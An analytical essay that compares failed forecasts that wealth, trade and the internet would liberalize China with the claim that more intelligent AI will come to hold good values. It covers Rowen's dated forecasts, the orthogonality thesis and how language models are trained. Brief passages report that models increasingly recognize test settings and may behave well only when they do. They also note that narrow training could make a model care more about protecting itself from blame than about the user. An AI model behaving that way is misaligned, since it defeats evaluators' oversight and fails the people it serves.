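# Failed forecasts that wealth would liberalize societies, and the claim that smarter AI will have good values

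## The two claims and the terms needed to compare them

Modernization theory is the view that economic development, through education, cities and a middle class, tends to make societies democratic and liberal. Political scientists have argued about it since the 1950s. In the 1990s and 2000s, it helped shape Western policy toward China, as many scholars and politicians expected prosperity to loosen one-party rule there. A few gave dates, including Henry Rowen, who forecast in *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* (2007) that Freedom House would rate China Partly Free by 2015 and Free by 2025. Freedom House is a US organization that classifies countries each year as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. China has since grown much richer, but Freedom House still rates it Not Free.

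The convergence claim, which some people now make about artificial intelligence, is that AI systems' values will become good as the systems become more intelligent. It has the same form as the claim about wealth: people pursue one good for their own reasons and expect a second to arrive without anyone aiming at it. The first good is income for governments and firms, and capability for AI developers. The second is liberal government in the claim about wealth and good values in the claim about AI. Capability means how well a system performs tasks across many fields, whatever its goals.

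The political scientists Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, call explanations of this type "endogenous" because the process of growth itself produces the outcome. On such an account, they write, democracy is "secreted out of dictatorships by economic development". The convergence claim is endogenous in much the same way, since it holds that intelligence itself produces good values.

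### Modernization theory and its causal routes

The standard statement of the theory is the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset's 1959 paper *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*. Lipset defined democracy as a system that offers regular constitutional opportunities to change the governing officials. (A liberal democracy also has such things as independent courts, free media and freedom of worship.) He sorted countries into more and less democratic groups and compared their averages. In Europe, the more democratic group had an income per person of $695 and one motor vehicle for every 17 people, compared with $308 and one for every 143 in the less democratic group. Literacy, urbanization and industrial employment were also higher in the more democratic groups, in both Europe and Latin America.

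A correlation like this does not show that growth brings democracy. As Przeworski and Limongi point out, dictatorships might fall for reasons unrelated to income, such as a lost war or the death of a founding ruler. If the democracies that follow survive in rich countries and collapse in poor ones, rich democracies will become more common over the decades even if growth never created one. Modernization theory proper makes a stronger claim, that democratization is the last stage of a single process that includes the growth of industry, cities, schooling and mass communication. Only that claim supports a forecast that a particular dictatorship will liberalize as it gets richer.

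Defenders of the claim that wealth liberalizes societies usually name three ways this happens. The oldest argument is about education. Lipset thought that schooling broadens people's outlook, teaches them why tolerance matters and makes extreme doctrines less attractive. His evidence included surveys showing that, within countries, education predicted support for minority rights and multi-party politics better than income or occupation did. He also admitted that Germany and France had been among the best-educated nations in Europe, and that this had not stabilized their democracies.

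In the middle-class route, growth changes a poor country's social structure from a pyramid with a wide base of poor people to something closer to a diamond. The large group in the middle then rewards moderate parties and punishes extreme ones. Lipset added that wealth lowers the stakes of politics. Powerful groups are readier to accept losing office when the loss does them little harm.

The legal route matters most for China. Investors want stable rules that courts enforce fairly, so a government that wants growth has to write laws and train lawyers, and citizens can then use those laws against officials. Rowen (2001) described this happening in *The Growth of Freedoms in China*. China had about 3,000 lawyers when its market reforms began and 110,000 by 1997, and a 1989 law created a basis for asking courts to review the acts of state agents. Rowen remarked that political liberalization and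 human rights had never been explicit goals of the legal reforms, so these changes are a clear example of the hoped-for by-product of pursuing growth.

All three routes are plausible, but none amounted to a worked-out theory. Rowen granted that "no strong theory" supported the link between income and freedom, and he rested his case on the strong observed correlation between them. The economist Robert Barro likewise judged, in *Determinants of Democracy* (1999), that theoretical models of the effect were not well developed.

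They also differed in how much they claimed. Lipset wrote that richer nations are more likely to sustain democracy, and that an exception such as Germany cannot by itself refute a statistical tendency. The version that reached policy was often much stronger. According to the Centre for Independent Studies (2015), an Australian think tank, Western engagement with China relied heavily on the argument that markets and prosperity will "inevitably and imminently" bring democracy there. China's failure to liberalize refutes the claim that democracy was inevitable, but it is harder to say how much it weakens a claim about probability.

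### Intelligence, final goals and the orthogonality thesis

Much of the claim about AI depends on what "intelligent" means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent is intelligent in this sense if it is good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. Some of the dispute is therefore about the word, because someone who thinks that real intelligence includes moral insight may accept Bostrom's thesis and object only to his use of "intelligent".

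A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), describes it as the agent's reason for being, to which it tailors everything else it does. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. It might learn geology, earn money and become an excellent judge of human character because these help it count.

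The orthogonality thesis is the claim that such combinations are possible. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. There are some odd exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not remain intelligent for long.

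Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" for uncorrelated variables, but the thesis does not claim that a system's intelligence gives no clue to its goals. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. Nor does the possibility of strange or hostile goals show that they are likely.

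### The strong and weak forms of the convergence claim

The convergence claim is that becoming more intelligent tends by itself to give a system good values, whatever values it started with. People who make this claim may mean either of two things.

The strong form of the claim is that any sufficiently intelligent agent becomes good, however its makers built it and whatever it first wanted. This directly contradicts the orthogonality thesis. If a brilliant agent that cares only about counting sand is even possible, the strong form is false, so the argument over it is mostly philosophical and concerns reason, moral truth and motive.

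The weak form holds that AI systems built roughly as today's are tend to become good as their capability grows. Someone who believes this can also accept the orthogonality thesis, because a tendency among the systems people build does not rule out the possibility of many kinds of bad systems that no one has built. Philosophy alone cannot settle whether the weak form is true. Settling it requires evidence about how values change across many systems of differing capability, and a way to tell whether intelligence caused the change or only accompanied it.

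The gap resembles the one between the claim in policy speeches that democratization was inevitable and Lipset's claim that wealth improves the chances of democracy. In both debates, it is tempting to defend the weak claim and then take reassurance that only the strong claim would justify.

### Agreement, correctness and motivation

"Convergence" is also ambiguous. If intelligent agents do come to hold similar values, this is good only if the values are the right ones and the agents act on them. Both claims tend to combine agreeing on values, having the right values and acting on them into a single event, although each can happen without the others.

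Intelligent agents can agree on a moral view and still be wrong. Educated free men in the ancient Mediterranean world largely agreed that slavery was acceptable, but that didn't make it acceptable. Two language models that learned from much the same text may also share an opinion simply because it was common in that text. To argue that shared values would also be correct, a defender of convergence normally needs moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and a reason to think that intelligent agents would find those truths.

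People can also judge correctly without acting on their judgement. An embezzler may know that theft is wrong and be able to explain why better than most honest people. Institutions can show the same gap. Under China's 1982 constitution, no organization is above the law, yet Rowen reported that the Communist Party remained outside the jurisdiction of the ordinary courts. For individuals, the philosophical view called motivational internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act right necessarily has some motivation to do it, though a stronger desire may still outweigh that motivation. David Hume denied that beliefs could move anyone to act without an accompanying desire. Bostrom draws on Hume to support his thesis but maintains that it does not depend on Hume's view.

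Finally, good conduct can come without good values. A shopkeeper may give correct change only because cheated customers do not return. This makes it harder to infer an AI system's values from its behaviour, especially since it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A model may therefore behave well in a test only because it has recognized the test.

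Modernization theory has corresponding gaps. Surveys showing that educated people favour tolerance are evidence about what citizens believe. They don't show whether citizens act on those beliefs, or whether a government with police and censors gives way when they do.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the evidence on the weak form comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, using a huge number of examples. The model gets its knowledge from this process rather than from rules that people write.

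Training has two main stages (Posit, *AI Newsletter*, 2026). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text, which gives it its general knowledge and much of its ability. A model that does this well can continue a letter from an honest person or a swindler, because the text contains both kinds of writing. In post-training, developers give the model tasks and reward the results they want. These rewards make the model better at mathematics or programming, and they also steer its manner and apparent values. Post-training has become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

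Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the character it wants the model to have in a long published document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, both to generate artificial training examples and to rank the model's responses. *Claude's Constitution* does not assume that intelligence alone will produce good values. It warns that training is "still far from perfect", that a given model could turn out to have harmful values, and that humans therefore need to be able to notice and correct the problem. It also expects narrow lessons to affect a model's behavior more broadly. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person asking, might come to care more about protecting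 itself from blame than about that person's needs.

This makes the convergence claim hard to test. When a capable model behaves well, the cause may be the human writing it learned from, the rewards its developers chose, or its intelligence. Only the last would be convergence in the sense of a good outcome that nobody aimed for. Newer models may behave better simply because companies have become better at training them.

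### Why a forecast about countries might bear on AI

Countries and minds are different kinds of things, so events in China cannot show whether a superintelligence could care only about counting grains of sand. The historical evidence therefore has little bearing on the orthogonality thesis or the strong form of convergence, but it may offer a lesson about forecasting. Modernization theorists saw wealth and liberalization occur together, found plausible ways for one to lead to the other, and expected the same in China, a large and unusual case. Anyone who observes that today's more capable models seem better behaved, and expects the same of far more capable systems, is making a similar projection.

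Modernization theorists had, if anything, better evidence for their forecast than people who predict that smarter AI will have good values. Przeworski and Limongi could draw on data from 135 countries over roughly forty years. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and a few companies built the leading models using similar methods and overlapping text. If the forecast with more evidence went wrong, that is some reason for caution about the one with less. Both claims are also convenient for people who already want economic growth or more capable AI, because they imply that trade or AI development will bring moral improvement without extra effort. That does not make the claims false, but it may mean that people have examined them less carefully than they should.

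The record also includes successes. In 2001, Rowen could point to Spain, Portugal, Chile, Argentina, Taiwan and South Korea, which had all become democracies at middling levels of income and remained democracies. China may be an exception to a sound rule, for reasons to do with its ruling party that have no counterpart in a neural network. The failed forecasts are evidence against the convergence claim only to the extent that the mistake lay in reasoning the two share. To find out whether it did, we need to look at what the forecasters predicted and why.

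## Henry Rowen's dated forecasts of freedom in China

At least four times between 1996 and 2011, Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor and former US assistant secretary of defense, gave a date for China's liberalization. Most people who expected China to liberalize never gave one. Rowen also tied each date to an income level, so we can check separately whether China became as rich as he expected and whether it became as free.

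### How the method works

Rowen started from Freedom House's ratings, which then used two scales running from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). One covered political rights, such as competitive elections, and the other covered civil liberties, such as free media and fair courts. His forecast took three steps:

1. Leave out the oil exporters and find the income above which every other country is at least Partly Free.
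2. Project China's income forward at an assumed rate of growth.
3. Read off the year in which China reaches the threshold.

In the 2001 version, Rowen put China's 1990 income at $1,750 a head and assumed growth of 4.5 percent a year. Over thirty years, that would multiply income by about 3.7, to roughly $6,500 in 2020, or $7,500 in 1998 prices. These figures are in international dollars, which adjust for the fact that a dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. In 1998, 31 countries other than oil exporters had incomes above $7,500. Colombia, Mexico and Singapore were Partly Free, and the other 28 were Free.

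In 1998, China's income was about $3,000 per person, and it scored 7 when Rowen converted the freedom ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. He compared it with Taiwan, which scored 25 at the same income in the mid-1970s and 92 by 2000. South Korea rose from 33 in 1974 to 83 in 1999. Taiwan's rise was encouraging, but China was already well behind the path it was supposed to follow.

Besides the curve, Rowen cited political changes within China. By the early 1990s, villagers had elected 90 percent of China's village committees. Delegates to the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, had begun to vote against the leadership in large numbers, and in 1998 only 53.7 percent of them approved the chief prosecutors' annual report. But Rowen also recorded how little power had shifted. Communist Party committees, which villagers did not elect, still had the final say on important matters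 such as land. In September 1999, Zhang Mingjun and three deputies defeated the official candidates in a village in Shandong province through a write-in campaign, and police arrested all four two weeks later.

Rowen's admission in 2001 that he had no strong theory was a retreat from his 1999 monograph, *Catch Up*, where he had described the link between economic and political development as "evidently a causal one". In 2001, he also considered two ways the forecast might fail. China's growth might fall short, though he thought 4.5 percent was cautious after two decades at 6 percent. Or the link between income and freedom might not hold in China, because its people had never known democracy and might prefer order. Rowen replied that people could have said the same, wrongly, about many new democracies.

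### Four versions of the forecast

Rowen published the first version of his forecast in 1996 in *The National Interest* as "The Short March". Its headline claim was that China would become a democracy around 2015, but the article itself predicted only that Freedom House would rate China at least Partly Free by then. In a short version for the Hoover Institution, Rowen projected an income of $7,000 per person in 2015 and a freedom score of about 33, Taiwan's score in 1984, when it was "on the verge of becoming much higher". He also acknowledged that "China might just be different".

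In 2001, Rowen postponed the date by five years, to 2020. A Stanford colleague, the economist Lawrence Lau, had told him that his starting figure of $1,950 for China's income in 1990 was too high. Rowen acknowledged that the date might appear to be "slipping one year per year", but wrote that the delay came from the correction and not from any change in China. But at 4.5 percent growth, the lower starting figure delays China's arrival at a given income by only about two and a half years, so something else in the calculation must account for the rest of the delay.

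The 2007 version moved the date back to 2015 and added a second forecast, that China would be Free by 2025. Rowen gave the details in a lecture published in Chinese as *中國經濟發展與自由* ("China's economic development and freedom", 2007). This time he used the threshold alongside a statistical model that Robert Barro had fitted to data from more than a hundred countries. In Barro's model, a country's past level of democracy matters less over time, and after about two decades income and primary schooling almost entirely determine how democratic the country is. Because income and schooling keep changing, the level of democracy that the model predicts changes too.

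Rowen put his own projections for China into the model, which gave electoral rights scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, of 23 for 2010, 40 for 2015, 56 for 2020 and 70 for 2025. He expected income per person to reach about $8,000 in 2015 and $12,000 in 2025, adjusted for purchasing power, and found it inconceivable that an educated population with $12,000 a head would still lack many electoral rights. He also admitted that he had been wrong in 1996 to expect elections to spread from villages to townships, the next level of government, within the decade. A few townships had tried them, but the authorities had stopped the experiments.

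In 2011, Rowen published a fourth version of his forecast in an article for the Hoover Institution. He raised the threshold to $17,000 in 2005 prices, which he expected China to reach between 2015 and 2017. He said that if growth stayed high, China would have a 50–50 chance of a Partly Free rating by 2017 and better odds after that.

### Scoring income and freedom separately

The income forecasts did well. According to Rowen's 2011 article, China would reach $17,000 by 2017 if it grew at 7 percent a year, which implies an income of about $11,500 in 2011. The 2001 threshold of $7,500 is roughly $9,000 in the same prices, so by these figures China passed it by about 2009, more than a decade early.

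Estimates of purchasing power vary widely, and others were lower. The Asian Century Institute's *China's democratic future??* (2014) put China's income at around $9,000, or about $6,500 in 1998 prices. Even from that level, growth of 6 or 7 percent a year would have taken China past the 2001 threshold by about 2016.

Incomes at market exchange rates exceeded the forecast by a wider margin. In 2007, Rowen had projected $3,000 a head by 2015 and $5,500 by 2025. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2017* listed $8,028. A stronger Chinese currency and American inflation explain much of the difference, but China had clearly not fallen short of the forecast.

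The freedom forecasts failed. For 2015, Freedom House (2016) rated China Not Free, with 16 points out of 100. It rated China's political rights 7, the worst possible rating, equivalent to 0 on the scale on which Rowen's model had predicted 40. The 2017 edition added a downward arrow, citing new security laws and heavy sentences for human rights lawyers and bloggers. For 2017, the year of the 50–50 forecast, Freedom House's *China* scored the country 14 and described the government as "increasingly repressive".

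China's score had dropped to 9 by the 2021 edition, which covers 2020, and then stayed there, according to *China Scores 9 Out Of 100 In 2025 World Freedom Report* (Wu, 2025). Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which covers 2025, again gives China 9 points, with 11 out of 60 for civil liberties and −2 out of 40 for political rights. The political rights score can be negative because Freedom House deducts points when a government deliberately changes the ethnic makeup of a territory. Rowen's model had predicted 70 for electoral rights by 2025.

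| Forecast | Expected income | Did income reach it? | Expected rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | About $7,000 by 2015 | Yes, or nearly, depending on the estimate | Partly Free by 2015 | Not Free (16/100) |
| 2001 | $7,500 in 1998 prices by 2020 | Yes, about four years early or more | Partly Free by 2020 | Not Free (9/100) |
| 2007 | About $8,000 by 2015 | Yes | Partly Free by 2015 | Not Free (16/100) |
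| 2007 | About $12,000 by 2025 | Yes | Free by 2025 | Not Free (9/100) |
| 2011 | $17,000 in 2005 prices by 2015–2017 | Roughly, on Rowen's figures | 50–50 chance of Partly Free by 2017 | Not Free (14/100) |

Rowen's 2011 forecast should be judged less harshly than the others, because one miss at even odds is weak evidence against it. But he had also said that the odds would rise after 2017, and China's category did not change in the next eight years.

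China did get rich, so Rowen must have been wrong that higher incomes would bring freedom, or at least wrong about how quickly they would. If China had stagnated, a defender could have said that nobody had tested the theory.

### Why there was always a threshold to find

Rowen's rule that no country above a certain income is Not Free is weaker than it looks, because such a threshold exists in almost any year. It lies just above the income of the richest country that Freedom House rates Not Free, leaving out oil exporters. The stronger evidence is that so many countries lie above the threshold and so few of them fall short of Free, but this is evidence of a correlation, which allows exceptions. The 31 countries also influenced one another, so they are weaker evidence than 31 unrelated cases would be.

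The threshold can also move as unfree countries get richer. In 2007, Rowen wrote that every country above $8,000 in 2005, leaving aside oil states, was at least Partly Free. By 2011, China was at about $11,500 on his own figures and still Not Free, which made it an exception to the rule. The 2011 article used a threshold of $17,000 and did not explain the increase. China was again below the threshold, so it no longer counted as an exception.

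Decisions about which countries to count had a similar effect. In a note to the 2007 lecture, Rowen dealt with two awkward cases. Russia had an income of $11,900, and Freedom House had recently downgraded it to Not Free. Rowen classed it as an oil state because oil and gas brought in over 60 percent of its export earnings. Thailand was above $8,000 and had just had a military coup. Rowen expected it to lose its rating but pointed out that coups are rare. He made both decisions after the cases had come up, and both kept the cases from counting against the rule. Both are still defensible. For example, a government funded by oil depends less on educated and productive citizens, so there is good reason to treat it differently.

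Singapore was a harder case than Colombia and Mexico. Those two were only just rich enough to be among the 31 countries of 1998, while Singapore was one of the richest places in Asia and still only Partly Free. By 2007, it was the only country above the threshold that was not Free. Rowen called it a "tiny island city-state" in a passage that China Digital Times reproduced from the *Chicago Tribune*. He took it more seriously in his Chinese lecture, where he cited one analysis that Singapore's government had credibly promised to protect people's property and that its citizens accepted limits on their freedom in return.

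Singapore is consistent with Rowen's forecast that China would become Partly Free, but it counts against his forecast that China would be Free by 2025, because it shows that a country can become very rich and still be only Partly Free. Singapore also may not remain an exception, since Rowen himself wrote that it was the model many Chinese leaders would choose.

### Objections at the time and later models

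Rowen's confidence was unusual among specialists. The journalist James Mann had accused American China experts of promising a democratic China that was not coming. A reply to Mann in *What’s Your China Fantasy?* (2007) said that the opening of China's politics was "an expectation to be realized over a long period of time, not a guarantee", and that few experts apart from Rowen and the political scientist Bruce Gilley had predicted quick democratization. So the failure of Rowen's dates does not show that the whole field was wrong, although many people who gave no date were relying on the same pattern of wealth leading to freedom. The *Journal of Democracy*, for instance, followed Rowen's 2007 essay with one called "China's Long March to Freedom", which the journal summarized as saying that the pursuit of dignity and human rights would come to the fore "in the coming years".

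Others doubted whether China would liberalize at all, as well as how soon. In "China's Stubborn Anti-Democracy", which the Hoover Institution published in 2007, Ying Ma questioned whether change was inevitable and pointed to Chinese nationalism and the resilience of the country's authoritarian system. A year later, the Centre for Independent Studies remarked that even if authoritarian China was on the wrong side of history, it was "doing a good job of defying it".

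One sceptic, the Harvard economist Ben Friedman, told a conference in Washington in August 2010 that China was the "one big exception" to the rule that rising living standards bring democracy. The Washington Times (2010) reported that he expected China to grow considerably but did not expect its political freedoms to change much over the next ten years. His forecast covered much the same decade as Rowen's fourth version and was far closer to what happened.

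In *The Longest March* (2017), the political scientist John Chin replicated Rowen's model and found that it did not predict democracy in China before 2030–35. According to the Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, the update used data from 140 countries between 1950 and 2015. Chin also doubted that pressure for change was building, because the government was popular and no major social group was demanding democracy.

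This result makes Rowen's failed forecasts somewhat weaker evidence against modernization theory, since it suggests that his dates were too early even by the theory's own standards. But two researchers using much the same model got dates at least five to ten years apart, so even if the model is right about the direction of change, policymakers could not have used it to plan for a particular decade.

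### The reply that change is only late

Defenders can answer that China is simply behind schedule. Rowen pointed out in 2007 that Taiwan had taken forty years to democratize. Counting forty years from China's 1988 law on village elections gives 2028. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader at the time, told the US secretary of state George Shultz in 1988 that China would be a democracy in fifty years, which gives 2038. (Rowen wondered whether Deng had really meant "Forget about it".)

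Barro had found that institutions respond slowly to social change, so a country that grows very fast will be less free for a while than its income suggests. Rowen made this point in his 2007 lecture, before the forecasts failed. But it can't excuse the 2007 forecast's failure, because Barro's model already allowed for slow institutions and still predicted a score of 40 by 2015 and 70 by 2025. Anyone who blames the delay on slow institutions now has to argue that they respond much more slowly than Barro estimated, and say how much more slowly.

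In *Why China will democratize*, a July 2017 post on the blog TheMoneyIllusion, the economist Scott Sumner argued that China would eventually become democratic. He wrote that China's thousands of years without democracy did not make it a special case, because every democratic country had gone thousands of years without democracy before adopting it. He expected most of China's population to be middle class by 2050 and put the odds of China becoming democratic at 95 percent. When readers objected that such odds mean nothing without a time limit, he offered "the next 100 million years" and later "a billion years". He was partly joking, and he was arguing against the claim that China would never democratize. Still, nothing that happens in his readers' lifetimes could prove the forecast wrong.

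Sumner also gave a testable version of the claim, with a 50 percent chance of change within his own lifetime. If that means about thirty years, as one reader guessed, the chance is just over 2 percent a year. If China was rich enough by 2015 and each year afterwards brought a 20 percent chance of change, the probability of ten years without change would have been only 11 percent, so the delay is considerable evidence against that view. At 10 percent a year, the probability is 35 percent, so the delay is weaker evidence and doesn't settle the question. At 2 percent a year, it is 82 percent, so the past decade is almost no evidence either way.

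A forecast without a date can therefore survive, but only if its defenders accept a slow rate of change. They should state that rate in advance, along with which countries count and what should happen along the way. Rowen did offer such signs, including township elections and a rising score for electoral rights, but neither of these appeared. A country that is late but on its way should be getting closer to freedom, even if unevenly, but China's total score fell from 16 to 9 between the 2016 and 2026 editions.

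A delay also harms anyone who acted on the forecast. Rowen described American policy in 2001 as a bet that a richer China would be democratic and "not highly threatening". He warned that the years before then would be hazardous, especially for Taiwan, because China's military power would be growing. If the change comes in 2050 instead of 2020, that hazardous period lasts thirty years longer.

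## The argument that trade and the internet would open China

The United States hoped that trade would open China, and its largest single step was a law granting the country permanent normal trade relations. President Bill Clinton asked Congress for the law in 2000, when China was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade. Until then, Congress had reviewed China's trading status every year. Congress could not keep China out of the WTO, so its vote decided only whether American firms would get the market access that China was promising to other members. Clinton signed the law that October, and China joined the WTO the following year.

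The commercial case for the deal was that China would cut many tariffs by half or more within five years, while the United States would only have to keep its market as open as it already was. Most critics accepted this but objected that the deal would reward and strengthen a repressive government. Clinton (2000) replied in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* that trade would help make China freer.

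### Clinton's case in March 2000

Proponents argued that trade would weaken the state's control over people's working lives, that the internet would defeat censorship, and that a richer public would demand a voice in government.

Clinton said that in the old system, people lived in government housing, worked in government factories or farms and read government newspapers, and state workplaces ran the schools, clinics and food shops. He argued that foreign competition would speed up the move to private jobs, leaving the government with "fewer instruments" to control people's lives. The number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and Clinton joked that censoring the internet was like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". He predicted that once people had the power to realize their dreams, they would "demand a greater say".

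Clinton said that WTO membership would not guarantee political reform, but would force China's leaders to face the choice sooner. He also said that those leaders knew opening the market could bring unemployment, unrest and "greater demands for freedom", and were going ahead anyway. Clinton took this as a reason to support them, but it was also a reason to suspect that they had a plan for staying in power.

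One of Clinton's own examples was Shenyang, a city of failing state factories where the government could not pay a promised bonus and faced a massive protest. The government then allowed limited local elections in which the Communist Party still chose the candidates. A party official said that letting "the masses have a say" was necessary "to improve social control". Clinton predicted that the official would be unable to put the genie of freedom back in the bottle, but the official had described the elections as a way to keep control.

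### Jobs outside the state

The economic part of the forecast largely came true. In *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, Johnston (2019) notes that Chinese tariffs are much lower than in the 1990s and fell most after China joined the WTO. Private firms now employ most of the country's urban workers.

But the state kept its power over people who left state jobs. Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, disappeared from public view for months after angering the Communist Party. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, describes this as a detention.

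Private firms also sold the government new tools of control. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese firms that produce facial-recognition AI, 1,095 of which had won contracts from the police or other public security agencies. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. Firms that won their first such contract in a place with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost 49 percent. Some of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, business growth and political control reinforced each other, whereas Clinton had expected private business to weaken the state's hold on people.

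### Censorship and the demand for news

The Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China, has operated since 2003. By the mid-2010s, it blocked 161 of the world's 1,000 most visited sites and 9 of the top 20 news sites, according to *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018). As Clinton predicted, people could get around the firewall. For $25 a month or less, they could use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends encrypted traffic through a server abroad. But only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for such a tool.

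Chen and Yang ran an experiment to test what would happen if access to the uncensored internet were free. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015, set aside the 331 who already used tools to get around censorship, and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a premium VPN for 18 months. They also encouraged some students, again chosen at random, to read foreign news, with two months of newsletters about blocked news sites and two months of quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

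Free access alone had almost no effect on what news the students read. Only 55 percent of those who received a VPN without encouragement activated it, while 86 percent of students who won a free video-streaming account activated that within a week. The active VPN users averaged 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly services such as Google and YouTube, but fewer than 5 percent of them regularly read foreign news.

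The newsletters made little difference either, but the quizzes led students with active accounts to spend 5.6 minutes a week on the *Times* site, and many continued to read it after the payments stopped. About 23 percent of the encouraged students later paid to renew their VPN. Chen and Yang doubt that fear of punishment was the main obstacle, because such small payments changed what students read. They think the students had underestimated the value of news they had never seen.

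Reading that news changed the students' opinions. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research center SCCEI, reports that their trust in the government was 21 percent lower than among students without access, and that they were 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. But Chen and Yang found no change in direct political action such as protest. The news did not spread far, either. If a student read about a censored event, a roommate became only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

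The experiment suggests that years of censorship had reduced demand for uncensored news as well as access to it. Clinton had assumed that people wanted such news and that only the government stood in the way. The participants were students at selective universities, so other Chinese people might respond differently, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey. In Chen and Yang's model, censorship survives even if many more students get free access, but it could break down if all of them also received the encouragement.

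### Unrest and the police response

The expectation that a richer public would want more say was at least partly right. Johnston cites surveys in which educated young city dwellers and people with closer ties to the world economy tend to hold more liberal views than other Chinese citizens. People also continued to protest despite the risks. A database of news reports used by Beraja and colleagues records 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

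They compared these events with police purchases of facial-recognition AI in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid local growth, might have caused both, so they repeated the analysis using only the differences in unrest that they could predict from local weather, such as thunder on days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

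Police use of this technology seems to have reduced unrest. Weather that favors unrest had a quarter less effect where the police had one standard deviation more of the technology, and half the effect where they had also built up a stock of high-resolution cameras. AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought made no detectable difference, which suggests that the reduction was not simply due to some local governments being more modern or better run.

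Beraja and colleagues' results show local governments responding quickly to public pressure. Most of the purchases came after unrest, so the police were mainly reacting. The national leadership had acted earlier, building the Great Firewall while most Chinese people were still offline. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and a drop in protests does not show that people have stopped wanting change.

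Trade can also spread these methods to other countries. In a later paper, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest at home. These imports coincided with a wider decline in the quality of those countries' institutions.

### How rulers allow growth but restrict opposition

In *Development and Democracy*, the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005) had already explained how a government could get richer without giving up control. They agreed with modernization theorists that growth increases the demand for political power. Growth also helps opponents organize, because it brings people into cities, improves communications and pays for education. But rulers can make organizing harder by restricting what Bueno de Mesquita and Downs called coordination goods, which opponents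 need but the economy can largely do without. These include the right to speak and demonstrate, protection from arbitrary arrest, a free press and broad access to higher education. Roads, clinics and primary schools pose much less political danger, so rulers can provide them generously.

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs tested the idea on about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. Coordination goods such as press freedom and civil liberties reduced an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 percent, while other public goods either made no difference or helped it survive. Except at the highest incomes, countries could keep growing while their governments restricted coordination goods. Governments that combined growth with these restrictions were more likely to survive, and their countries were less likely to democratize for at least five to ten years. On this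 view, China is a typical case of growth under autocracy rather than an exception to a rule that growth brings liberalization.

These findings are correlations. A government that is already losing control may allow a free press, so its weakness might explain both the free press and its fall. China fits the theory only in part. Its treatment of VPNs fits well. Chen and Yang report that the authorities shut off some cheaper services during the legislature's annual session but leave most tools alone for most of the year, presumably because businesses need them. Higher education fits badly, since China has greatly expanded its universities since the late 1990s and the Party has remained in control.

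Still, the theory accounts for how the government responds to the pressure that growth creates, which Rowen's income threshold left out. Clinton did consider the government's response but drew the wrong lesson from it. He argued that China's attempts to control the internet proved how much the internet threatened the status quo. Those attempts were good evidence that the leaders felt threatened, but not that they would lose. Similarly, the Princeton scholar Aaron Friedberg later wrote that Washington as a whole had underestimated the Party's "resilience, resourcefulness, and ruthlessness", in a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*. Forecasting is harder when the subject can notice pressure and adapt to it, as an AI model does if it behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

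### Whether policymakers forecast democracy

By 2018, many people in Washington thought engagement, the policy of building economic and diplomatic ties with China, had failed. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both served in the Obama administration, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that engagement had "not brought political and economic openness". The US Trade Representative said that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry to the WTO. Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) quotes both as examples of an increasingly common view.

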